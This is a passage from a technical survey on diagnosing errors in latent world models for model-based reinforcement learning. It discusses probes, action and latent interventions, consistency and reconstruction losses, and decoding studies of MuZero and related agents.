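Several results show how little a probe's success on encoded latents can reveal about planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) fitted linear probes to five versions of LeWorldModel on PushT:

| Version | Planning success | R² for the physical state |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.3% | 0.90 |
| With an added loss for recovering the action | 64.0% | 0.89 |
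| With all the added prediction heads | 71.3% | 0.89 |
| The paper's full method | 92.7% | 0.90 |
| Without the loss that prevents collapse | 2.0% | −6.14 |

The probe easily detected the collapsed model. Among the other four, success differed by 43 points while the probe scores barely moved.

Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM on TwoRoom, even though probes recovered the agent's position from its latents at least as accurately as from PLDM's. They therefore suggest that the problem lies in the dynamics or the planning procedure, not in a less informative representation. The probe results are evidence against missing information, but the encoder could still be at fault. Min and colleagues found that TwoRoom plans were ranked poorly even when the ranking used encodings of the real outcomes, so the position may be easy to recover but have too little influence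 on latent distance.

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, asked which measurements go with planning success across many trained models. They compared the R² of a physical-state probe with straightness, which measures how straight the latent paths are, and empowerment, which measures how many distinguishable futures the actions can produce. They also proposed a score of their own:

$$\text{VIScore} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\cdot \min\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}, 1\right)\cdot (1 - p)$$

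In the first factor, d is the latent distance that matches the task's tolerance for success, and σ is the typical error at the end of a rollout. If σ is half of d, the factor is 0.68. The second factor is the empowerment m, capped at a level τ that counts as sufficient. For the third factor, Wu and colleagues set the goal to the place an expert's actions had led, then searched for other plans. They define p as the share of cases in which the model rated another plan above the expert's, so a high p means the search is exploiting the model's mistakes.

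The rank correlations with success, pooled across tasks, were:

| Tested on | Probe | Straightness | Empowerment | VIScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs | 0.61 | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| New training methods | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| A new maze task | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

VIScore did better than the probe in every row. Empowerment did worse than the probe in the first two rows, but among the new training runs it did better within each of the three tasks. VIScore's advantage is unsurprising, since it also covers the dynamics and the search. But it did not predict success on Cube. Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to gripping the block, an all-or-nothing event that the score doesn't measure.

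### Changing the action

As the previous section showed, a planner's choice depends on the differences between the predicted outcomes of actions. Suppose a simulated cheetah reaches a speed of 5.1 after one action and 4.9 after another, but the model predicts 4.9 and 5.1. Each prediction is off by only 0.2, but the planner picks the action that leads to the lower speed.

An action intervention tests the difference directly. From the same starting state, the experimenter runs two action sequences, a and a′, in both the environment and the model. Let q be the real outcome and $\hat q$ the probe's reading of the model's unrolled latent. The test compares

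$$\Delta q = q(a') - q(a) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \widehat{\Delta q} = \hat q(a') - \hat q(a)$$

In the example, the real effect is −0.2 and the predicted one is +0.2.

Vakalis built an audit on this comparison, with two checks before the main test:

- Capture: the probe must read the current quantity from encodings of real starting states.
- Resolution: the probe must detect the real effect of changing the action, using encodings of the real final observations.
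- Propagation: the audit then compares the effect in the model's imagined latents with the real one. The baselines are a prediction of no effect and the probe's error on the re-encoded latents.

If either check fails, the audit gives no verdict on the model's predictions. For the cheetah, the quantity was the speed of its torso after five steps. Vakalis fixed the probe in advance and then tested it on 96 groups of cases, each with three starting states and six changes of action. A second task, Finger Spin, used the velocity of a spinning hinge. All the scores below are R²:

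| Task and model | Runs | Current quantity | Real effect, re-encoded | Effect in imagined latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | 5 | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

In all 11 runs, the probe was less accurate on the imagined latents than on the re-encoded ones. In four of them, the imagined effects were worse than predicting no effect. On the cheetah task, LeWorldModel's latents responded to the change of action and moved in broadly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. But the part of the movement that the probe decodes as speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. PreJEPA's predicted effects shrank towards zero instead.

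The two checks make this a better test than an ordinary probe on a rollout, but they test the probe only on encoded latents, so a mismatch between the probe and the imagined latents could explain part of the drop. The cheetah result is also weak because the probe could barely resolve the real effects there. Finger Spin is more convincing on this point because the probe resolved the real effects well and still lost accuracy on imagined latents in every run.

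The audit was inconclusive for TD-MPC2. In three independently trained runs, the probe could read the current speed from states typical of the agent's play but could not resolve the real effects of changing the action. It could not read the speed from random states.

### Reward prediction and intervention errors

Vakalis also tested five released sizes of TD-MPC2 on the cheetah task, using a simpler measure that pools prediction errors on many physical quantities without separating their causes. Return fell as this pooled error grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90, while the reward-prediction error stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting physical quantities, and its return collapsed.

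Monitoring only the reward loss would have missed the problem, and Vakalis concludes that reward fit does not show whether a model predicts the effects of actions correctly. The results are good evidence for that conclusion but weak evidence that the physical errors caused the low returns. With five checkpoints, a correlation of −0.90 is one swap away from a perfect inverse ordering, and unrelated rankings would come at least that close about 4% of the time. The five models also share a training recipe.

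Value equivalence makes the result harder to interpret. When Vakalis restricted the physical error to directions that affect value, the restricted error ranked the five models in the same order as a Bellman-residual measure. The full error agreed with that measure only weakly (0.30). The extra information in the full error therefore came from quantities that don't affect value, which a value-equivalent model need not predict accurately.

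Training on rewards did not guarantee good physical predictions either. On the cheetah task, three LeWorldModel runs trained without rewards had an average error of 0.384 on this measure, against 0.840 for TD-MPC2. The two models took different kinds of input, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rewards alone. LeWorldModel also did badly in the audit of action effects. A model can predict speeds fairly well on average and still get the small differences between actions wrong.

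### Changing the latent

An experimenter can also edit the latent itself. A common edit adds a multiple of a probe's weights:

$$z' = z + \gamma w$$

Testing probes by editing activations became well known through Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from earlier moves. Researchers edited its activations so that a probe decoded a board with one piece changed, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the new board. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats this edit in networks trained on several versions of the game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that probes mainly support the claim that the information is present, while edits mainly support the claim that the network uses it. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* reports correlations above 0.95 in its interventions on IRIS and DIAMOND and concludes that these models use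 the game state its probes found.

Editing MuZero's latent state could test its value head. Suppose a probe reads the enemy's position from encoded latents, but changing that position in the latent doesn't change the head's output. If moving the enemy in the simulator changes the true value by 3 points, the error is in the value head, which isn't using information that the encoder kept.

However, the lack of a response to an edit is weaker evidence than a response. Take the latents in which both numbers equal the enemy's position and the head uses only the first. A probe that reads only the second number is perfectly accurate on real observations, but editing that number doesn't change the head's output, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the head ignores the enemy. Refitting the head, as in the previous section, would be a useful check. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study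 of a chess-playing language model, warns that the choice of what to change, what to replace it with and what to measure can alter the conclusion. It therefore applies six interventions to the same latents.

The model's response to an edit also has to be correct. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, compared edited rollouts with a simulator of two colliding discs. They recorded how changing one disc's velocity altered the model's 192-number hidden state, and extracted the four main directions of change. A fitted formula then converted any requested velocity change into an edit along those directions. They applied the edit once and let the model run for 12 steps with no further observations.

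The edited rollouts followed the simulator's new trajectories closely enough to pass tests fixed in advance, including a requirement to replicate in two of three newly trained models. Edits to position failed the controls for specificity. The four directions don't fully describe the motion, because the edit's effect quickly spread to the rest of the hidden state.

A successful edit can help to distinguish errors in h from errors in g. If correcting one disc's velocity in the starting latent fixes a faulty rollout, then the starting latent was at fault and g can handle the velocity. However, Liu and Chen trained their model on examples with altered velocities, so an ordinary agent, trained without them, may respond less cleanly to such edits.

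### Accurate forecasts with wrong responses

In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether TD-MPC2 had learned how a pendulum moves or had only memorised trajectories. They trained 35 models, five for each of seven settings. They first compared the models' forecasts with those of several simple substitutes, including one that looked up the most similar stored observation. The trained models' ten-step forecasts were significantly better than the best substitute's in six of the seven settings.

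They then changed the starting latent and compared the model's response with the simulator's response to the matching change of state. The edits stayed within a subspace chosen to cover at least 99% of the variance in how the encoder's output responds to the state. A fitted affine map converted the latents to observations. With $\Delta y_k$ as the real change after k steps, $\Delta\hat y_k$ as the model's, and δ as a small constant that prevents division by zero, the relative error is

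$$\frac{\lVert \Delta \hat y_k - \Delta y_k \rVert}{\lVert \Delta y_k \rVert + \delta}$$

A model that didn't respond at all would score 1. The averages were:

| Steps | Baseline setting | Range over all seven settings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 1.29 to 1.61 |
| 25 | 2.09 | 1.73 to 2.27 |

At 10 and 25 steps, all seven settings did worse than predicting no change. At five steps, four did slightly better. The measure doesn't distinguish a response in the wrong direction from one that is too large. For example, if the real change is 3, predicted changes of −3 and 9 both score 2.

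The ten-step result is the most informative because the models' ordinary forecasts were still much more accurate than the lookup method's, yet their responses to edits were wrong. A model can therefore look accurate on ordinary trajectories and still respond badly to a change in its latent state. The poor responses at 25 steps add little evidence, since by then the ordinary forecasts were no longer significantly better than predicting no motion.

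That doesn't establish that g is at fault. Francisco and colleagues note that the numbers depend on the affine map, the subspace and how they edited the latents, and that the model may represent the relevant dynamics nonlinearly or outside the subspace. They also ran the test on states unlike the training data, with the pendulum spinning unusually fast, where the encoder, the dynamics and the map back to observations could all have been inaccurate.

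### What each test can answer

For a MuZero agent, probes and interventions are most useful for narrow questions about one quantity at a time:

| Question | Test | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Did h keep the enemy's position? | Probe encoded latents and compare with a probe on the raw input | A failed probe may be too simple |
| Does the position survive five steps of g? | Fit a new probe to unrolled latents and compare with a probe given the starting latent and the actions | The new probe may correct g's regular errors |
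| Does the value head use the position? | Edit it in the latent and compare the change in value with the true change | The edit may miss the direction that the head uses |
| Does the model respond correctly to actions? | Change the action in the model and the environment and compare the rewards | The test covers h, g and the reward prediction together |

The last test needs no probe, because MuZero predicts rewards itself. It is also the only one of the four tests whose result stays the same however the latents are relabelled. A nonlinear relabelling can make a linear probe fail or make a sensible edit meaningless.

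## Reconstruction and consistency losses

Probes and edits work on the latents that training has already produced. An engineer can instead change the training by adding a reconstruction loss, which makes latents easier to decode, or a consistency loss, which makes them easier to compare with encodings of real observations. De Vries and colleagues tried both on small MuZero agents in 2021, and researchers have since used them in larger agents. These losses make errors easier to locate, but training with them produces a different agent from the one the engineer wanted to diagnose.

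### The two losses

The reconstruction loss trains a decoder d to rebuild each observation, and the consistency loss pulls each unrolled latent towards the re-encoded one. With any measures of difference $\ell^d$ and $\ell^c$, they are:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell^d\big(o_{t+k},\, d(z_t^k)\big) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^c\big(z_{t+k}^0,\, z_t^k\big)$$

The agent trains on MuZero's loss plus $\lambda_d \mathcal{L}_d + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c$, where $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_c$ weight the two added losses. When both weights are zero, the agent is plain MuZero.

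In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) present EfficientZero, the best-known agent with a consistency loss, which they designed to learn Atari games from two hours of play. They argue that rewards, values and policies provide too little signal to learn a model from so little data. A reward is a single number, often zero, while a re-encoded latent gives g at least a few hundred numbers to match. Voelcker and colleagues add that consistency losses let a model learn meaningful transitions before the value function is accurate.

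EfficientZero passes the latents through two small extra networks, $P_1$ and $P_2$, before comparing them:

$$\ell^c = -\cos\Big(\mathrm{sg}\big[P_1(z_{t+k}^0)\big],\; P_2\big(P_1(z_t^k)\big)\Big)$$

Here sg means stop-gradient. Training treats the vector inside it as a fixed target, so the loss pulls the unrolled latent towards the re-encoded one and not the other way round.

Removing the consistency loss cut EfficientZero's mean score over 26 games from 1.943 to 0.881, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The median fell from 1.090 to 0.340. Removing either of EfficientZero's other two changes to MuZero lowered both scores less. The consistency loss didn't help in every game. In Alien, the agent scored 809 points with it and 961 without it.

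*LightZero* also found mixed effects. In a maze task with rare rewards, only MuZero with the consistency loss came close to the best possible score, ahead of plain MuZero and two versions of EfficientZero. In tic-tac-toe, the loss slowed early learning. *LightZero* suggests that aligning the latents of successive boards, which differ in only one square, may have interfered with the rest of the training.

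### A readable state and a shared coordinate system

For attribution, a decoder provides a state that people can read. If the enemy appears in the picture decoded from an encoded latent and in the pictures decoded after one and two steps of g, but is missing after three, the engineer knows to examine the third step. The doubts about probes from the previous section still apply, since a decoder is a very large probe.

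A consistency loss gives the encoder and g a shared coordinate system. In the earlier example, the real observation encoded to latent 2 but g returned latent 3, which was not an error under MuZero's loss. With a consistency loss, g's target is 2, so returning 3 is an error under one of the agent's training objectives. If g returns 2 and the value is still wrong, the error must lie in the head or the encoder. This settles cases where the error could have been assigned to either g or the head, but only because the engineer has added a requirement that plain MuZero does not have.

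EfficientZero's version of the loss enforces this requirement only loosely, because $P_1$ can discard part of the latent and cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. Suppose $P_1$ passes on only the first two of a latent's three numbers and $P_2$ changes nothing. If the re-encoded latent is (1, 2, 0) and the unrolled one is (2, 4, 9), the loss is at its minimum, although the value head may depend on the third number. Comparing the latents directly, or better still the heads' outputs, is therefore a more reliable check than the loss curve.

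*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trains a multi-task agent for simulated humanoids with a different kind of consistency loss, which aligns the agent's reward predictions with its value predictions. Relabelling the latents can't affect this loss because it compares outputs rather than latent coordinates. But the two predictions can agree and both be wrong, so this loss can't replace a comparison with the real environment.

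### Decoders that leave the agent alone

A decoder trained along with the agent sends gradients into h and g, which push the latents towards features that are easy to reconstruct. An engineer can prevent this and leave the agent unchanged by using a stop-gradient, or by training the decoder after freezing the agent. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains the decoder after freezing the model, in its case a joint-embedding model, which has no decoder of its own.

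Ye and colleagues froze two agents, one trained with the consistency loss and one without it, and trained a decoder for each. Both decoders could rebuild the current screen from the encoder's latents. Only the decoder for the agent trained with the loss produced recognisable screens from unrolled latents.

Ye and colleagues conclude from the poor reconstructions only that the latents from g had shifted away from those of the encoder, not that g had lost the screen's contents. They describe the decoder as learning to rebuild an observation from its encoding. If it never trained on unrolled latents, it may have been unable to decode them even if they still held the screen's contents. A second decoder trained on unrolled latents would show whether they did.

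*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared a decoder that influenced the agent's training with one that didn't. It examined decoded images from two games in Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels. In Chaser, the agent trained with a reconstruction loss could predict its character's position several steps ahead. Without that loss, the agent's latents held the character's precise position only for the current step.

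That is evidence about plain MuZero, because a stop-gradient kept the decoder from influencing it. But the two decoders seem to have been trained differently. The reconstruction loss included an extra term for the worst pixel, which forces a decoder to draw small objects, while the plain agent's decoder minimised only the average error. This may explain some of the difference in the pictures.

### Decoding MuZero in five games

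The most detailed study of decoded latents in MuZero is *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, which Hung Guei and three colleagues posted in November 2024 and revised in July 2025. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and the decoders' gradients also updated the agents. Training unrolled the dynamics network g for five steps in every game. The Atari agents also had a consistency loss, and their decoder loss had a weight of 25, compared with 1 for the board game agents.

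In the board games, the decoder rebuilt the encoder's whole input, which in Go includes the stone positions from the last eight turns. In Atari, it rebuilt only the latest frame, although the encoder receives eight. A decoded Atari screen therefore can't show whether the latent contains a ball's speed.

Guei and colleagues first decoded latents directly from the encoder. The decoder reproduced the stones accurately and most of the Atari outlines correctly for positions from late in training. For positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer reached, it drew stones that weren't there and left out bricks, ghosts and balls.

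They then decoded latents after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of g. The board positions stayed mostly clear for a few steps but had blurred by step 20. The Atari screens got worse sooner, starting with small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts.

An object missing from a decoded image may still be represented in the latent. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't draw the ball even from an encoded latent with no unrolling, yet the agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly do without tracking the ball. The decoder probably missed the ball because it is so small. If the ball covers 8 of a frame's 9,216 pixels, a decoder that leaves it out still gets over 99.9% of the pixels right. An engineer who relied on the decoded image alone would blame the encoder for losing information that the agent was evidently using.

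Guei and colleagues also plotted the decoded observations of whole games. In the board games, the decoded path stayed close to the real one even when g unrolled from the first position. In Atari, it stayed close only when g unrolled for five steps. They suggest this is because training unrolls g for only five steps, but the board-game agents had the same limit and didn't drift. Atari's greater visual complexity, which they also mention, seems to explain the difference between the games better.

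In Go and Gomoku, the model predicted the first player's moves better than the second player's. In Pong, the reward and value errors spiked at regular intervals because the predicted rewards were mistimed. Such timing errors have little effect on the discounted sum of rewards. If the agent loses a point at step 12 and the model predicts the loss at step 13, the reward is wrong by a full point at both steps, but with Guei and colleagues' discount factor of 0.997, the discounted sum is off by only about 0.003. EfficientZero avoids the problem by predicting the running sum of rewards instead of each reward.

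### Blurred pictures and correct values

Guei and colleagues decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree to find out what happens when the search continues past the end of a game. Legal positions came out clear, but nodes beyond the end of the game or after an illegal move, such as placing a stone on an occupied square, came out blurred.

The values did not deteriorate in the same way. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the model still valued the position as a win for Black. Guei and colleagues then took 500 games from late in training, unrolled g from the first move to the last, and continued for 100 more steps. The predicted value stayed close to the true result for about ten steps past the end of the game.

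Value equivalence allows the value at these nodes to be accurate even though the reconstruction is poor. Once a game is over, g only has to preserve whatever the value head uses to identify the winner, and the rest of the board can be lost. A blurred reconstruction shows that the latent is unfamiliar to the decoder, but only a separate check of the values shows whether planning suffers.

### Averaging in the search tree

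Guei and colleagues wanted to explain how MuZero plays so well with a model that gets worse at every step. Their answer is that the search averages many values, and that errors in opposite directions cancel. They measured this by comparing averages over N consecutive states:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v\big(z_{t-1}^{\,n}\big) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v\big(z_{t+n-1}^{0}\big)$$

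The first average uses latents that g has unrolled for 1 to N steps, and the second uses encodings of the real observations. N is set to match the average depth of the search tree. In Go and Gomoku, N = 15 corresponds to 400 simulations and N = 30 to more than 10,000. Averaging greatly reduced the error in Go and made no real difference in Pong. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2.

They also give a theoretical argument. Let $\mu_i$ be the true expected value of action i, and $\delta_{i,t}$ the error in the value that the search gets on its t-th try of that action. After $n_i$ tries, the search's estimate is

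$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \frac{\delta_{i,1} + \delta_{i,2} + \cdots + \delta_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

A standard theorem guarantees that tree search converges to the best action as the number of simulations grows. Guei and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds if the average error $\Delta_i$ shrinks to zero. They assume that individual errors grow with depth, but that their average tends to shrink as the search averages over more of them.

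The argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which comes from the plots that the argument is meant to explain. The assumption also doesn't hold in Pong, where the errors mostly have the same sign.

Another problem is that the plots follow moves from recorded games, while a search selects which moves to explore. Suppose action A is worth 0.6. Action B leads to two continuations, each truly worth 0.5, but the model values one at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. The two errors cancel in a plain average, but the search visits the higher-valued continuation more often. If it goes there nine times out of ten, its estimate for B is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and it wrongly selects B over A.

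However, errors that all actions share leave the ranking correct even if they don't cancel, which may partly explain why Pong's one-sided errors do no visible harm.

Guei and colleagues tested how well the agents played with larger searches. In Go and Gomoku, more simulations improved play. In Pong, the score stayed at its maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because value errors had built up.

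That explanation is plausible but untested, because the averaging experiment covered only Go, Gomoku and Pong, and not Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the two games in which large searches made play worse. If averaging failed to reduce the errors in those two games, that would support the explanation considerably. Even then, g might not be the cause. The Atari agents had trained with only 18 simulations per move, and in Hamrick and colleagues' maze experiment, play eventually got worse with larger searches even when a simulator supplied the transitions.

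### Whether the diagnosis applies to plain MuZero

All of Guei and colleagues' pictures come from agents trained with a decoder loss. This loss rewards h for encoding anything visible, and g for carrying it forward, whether or not it affects the value. An agent trained without a decoder might stop representing the ghosts after two steps, while one trained with a decoder keeps them for ten. It might also use the spare capacity to predict values better. Diagnosing the agent with a decoder could therefore lead an engineer to overestimate or underestimate the errors of the agent without one.

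The objection doesn't arise when the decoder is part of the agent. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, built a Dreamer-style agent for games with hidden information, in which the players' networks take decoded observations as input during imagined play. A decoding error there is an error of the agent. Separate heads predict the reward, the end of the game, the legal actions and each player's observation, so an engineer can see which of these predictions is wrong. (The head where an error shows up may of course have received a bad latent.)

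For MuZero, the usual reply is that the decoder barely affects playing strength. Guei and colleagues trained a second agent for each game with the decoder's weight set to zero:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1089 | 1000 | Elo rating |
| Gomoku | 1049 | 1000 | Elo rating |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Average return |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Average return |
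| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 | Average return |

They conclude that the decoder has no significant effect overall, which agrees with what Hamrick and colleagues found when they added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in five other environments.

Some of the differences aren't small, though. A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about five games in eight, and the Ms. Pacman score rose by 21%. These differences could be due to chance in training, since each comparison in the table seems to be between just two agents. When Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the two losses in Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 with no clear trend. If ratings vary that much for no clear reason, comparing two agents can neither establish nor rule out a moderate effect of the decoder.

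Another weakness of the Atari rows is that the agents in the right-hand column kept the consistency loss, so none of them is plain MuZero. This loss changed EfficientZero's scores substantially, so it may have affected these results too.

### Equal strength and different models

Two agents of exactly equal strength can still differ in every respect that matters for attribution. A score adds up the results of thousands of decisions, so it can come out the same when one agent has a better model and the other a better value head. They can even choose the same moves for different reasons, if the policy prior keeps the search away from situations where one of the models is wrong.

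Hamrick and colleagues found that a reconstruction loss left the full agent's performance about the same. They also trained a variant that used search only to compute its training targets and chose its moves directly from the policy prior. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a double pendulum for rare rewards, this variant learned nothing without the reconstruction loss but began to earn rewards with it. They infer that the model learned without the loss was impoverished, which the full agent's score had not shown.

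Anand and colleagues also found that agents with equal training rewards performed differently on levels they had never seen, and that those trained with added losses generally did better. In the main test, plain MuZero had a normalised score of 0.50 on new levels. Reconstruction raised it to 0.57, and two losses on future latents raised it to 0.63 and 0.64. With only ten training levels, the losses hardly helped, so testing only in that setting would have shown almost no difference between the agents.

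Board games with known solutions allow an even finer test, because comparing agents with perfect play can show differences that ordinary match results are too coarse to measure. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) made this comparison for AlphaZero-style agents in Connect Four and Chomp. The agents were strong but often failed to stay on the winning line, and extra supervision brought them much closer to it.

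The best evidence from MuZero itself is Guei and colleagues' experiment with the loss weights in Breakout. These are the average returns, including the agent without a decoder from the table above:

| Consistency weight | Decoder weight 0 | 1 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 351 | 351 | 331 | 367 |
| 1 | 383 | 384 | 382 | 359 | 359 |

The pictures changed much more than the scores. They were mostly wrong with a decoder weight of 15 or less and far better at 25 or more. Adding the consistency loss also made them markedly clearer. Guei and colleagues see no clear trend in the scores, and the first row has none, but in the second row the score drops by about 24 points exactly where the pictures become good. With so few agents, this may be chance. If it isn't, the agents whose pictures people can read play slightly worse than the others.

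The score cannot show which agent's decoded pictures are reliable in either case. Agents with decoder weights of 0, 1 and 15 are equally strong, but a diagnosis based on the pictures from the agents with weights 1 and 15 would have been mostly wrong. The pictures are better at weight 25, but this does not prove that the latents changed, because a larger weight also trains the decoder harder. Testing whether they changed would require freezing each agent and training a new decoder for it, with the same data and settings every time.

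### Checks for carrying a diagnosis over

Several further checks could support applying a diagnosis to the plain agent. These proposals follow from the arguments above, and as of late 2026 no published study of MuZero seems to have run them together.

- Decode both agents afterwards. Freeze the plain agent and the agent with the added loss, and train new decoders on the encoded and unrolled latents of each. If the ghosts disappear at about the same step in both, the original pictures are a fair guide to the plain agent.
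- Compare outputs. Give both agents the same starting positions and action sequences, and compare their reward and value errors at each step. No relabelling can affect the result.
- Split the value error in both. On the same positions, replace unrolled latents with re-encoded ones and measure both terms of the error. If the term involving g is −3 in the plain agent and −0.5 in the other, the added loss has repaired the fault that the engineer was looking for.
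- Lower the weight. Train agents with smaller and smaller decoder weights. A diagnosis that stays the same as the weight approaches zero probably holds at zero, and one that fades was a product of the loss.
- Predict new failures. Use the readable agent to list positions that the plain agent should misjudge, and then test the plain agent on them.

These comparisons all need a baseline, because two plain agents that start from different random weights will also disagree. Suppose the engineer lists the 100 positions that each agent misjudges most. If two plain agents typically share 60 of them, and a plain agent shares 58 with the agent that has a decoder, the added loss has made little difference. If the plain agent and the agent with the decoder share only 20, the diagnosis mostly describes the agent with the decoder.

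The predictive test seems the most convincing, since it can fail even if the two agents look alike on average. A small group could also do the work, since the experiments in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* ran on a single machine with four graphics cards, and its project page provides the code and trained models for all five games. The released models all have decoders, so the plain agents would have to be trained separately, and in Atari they would also have to be trained without the consistency loss.
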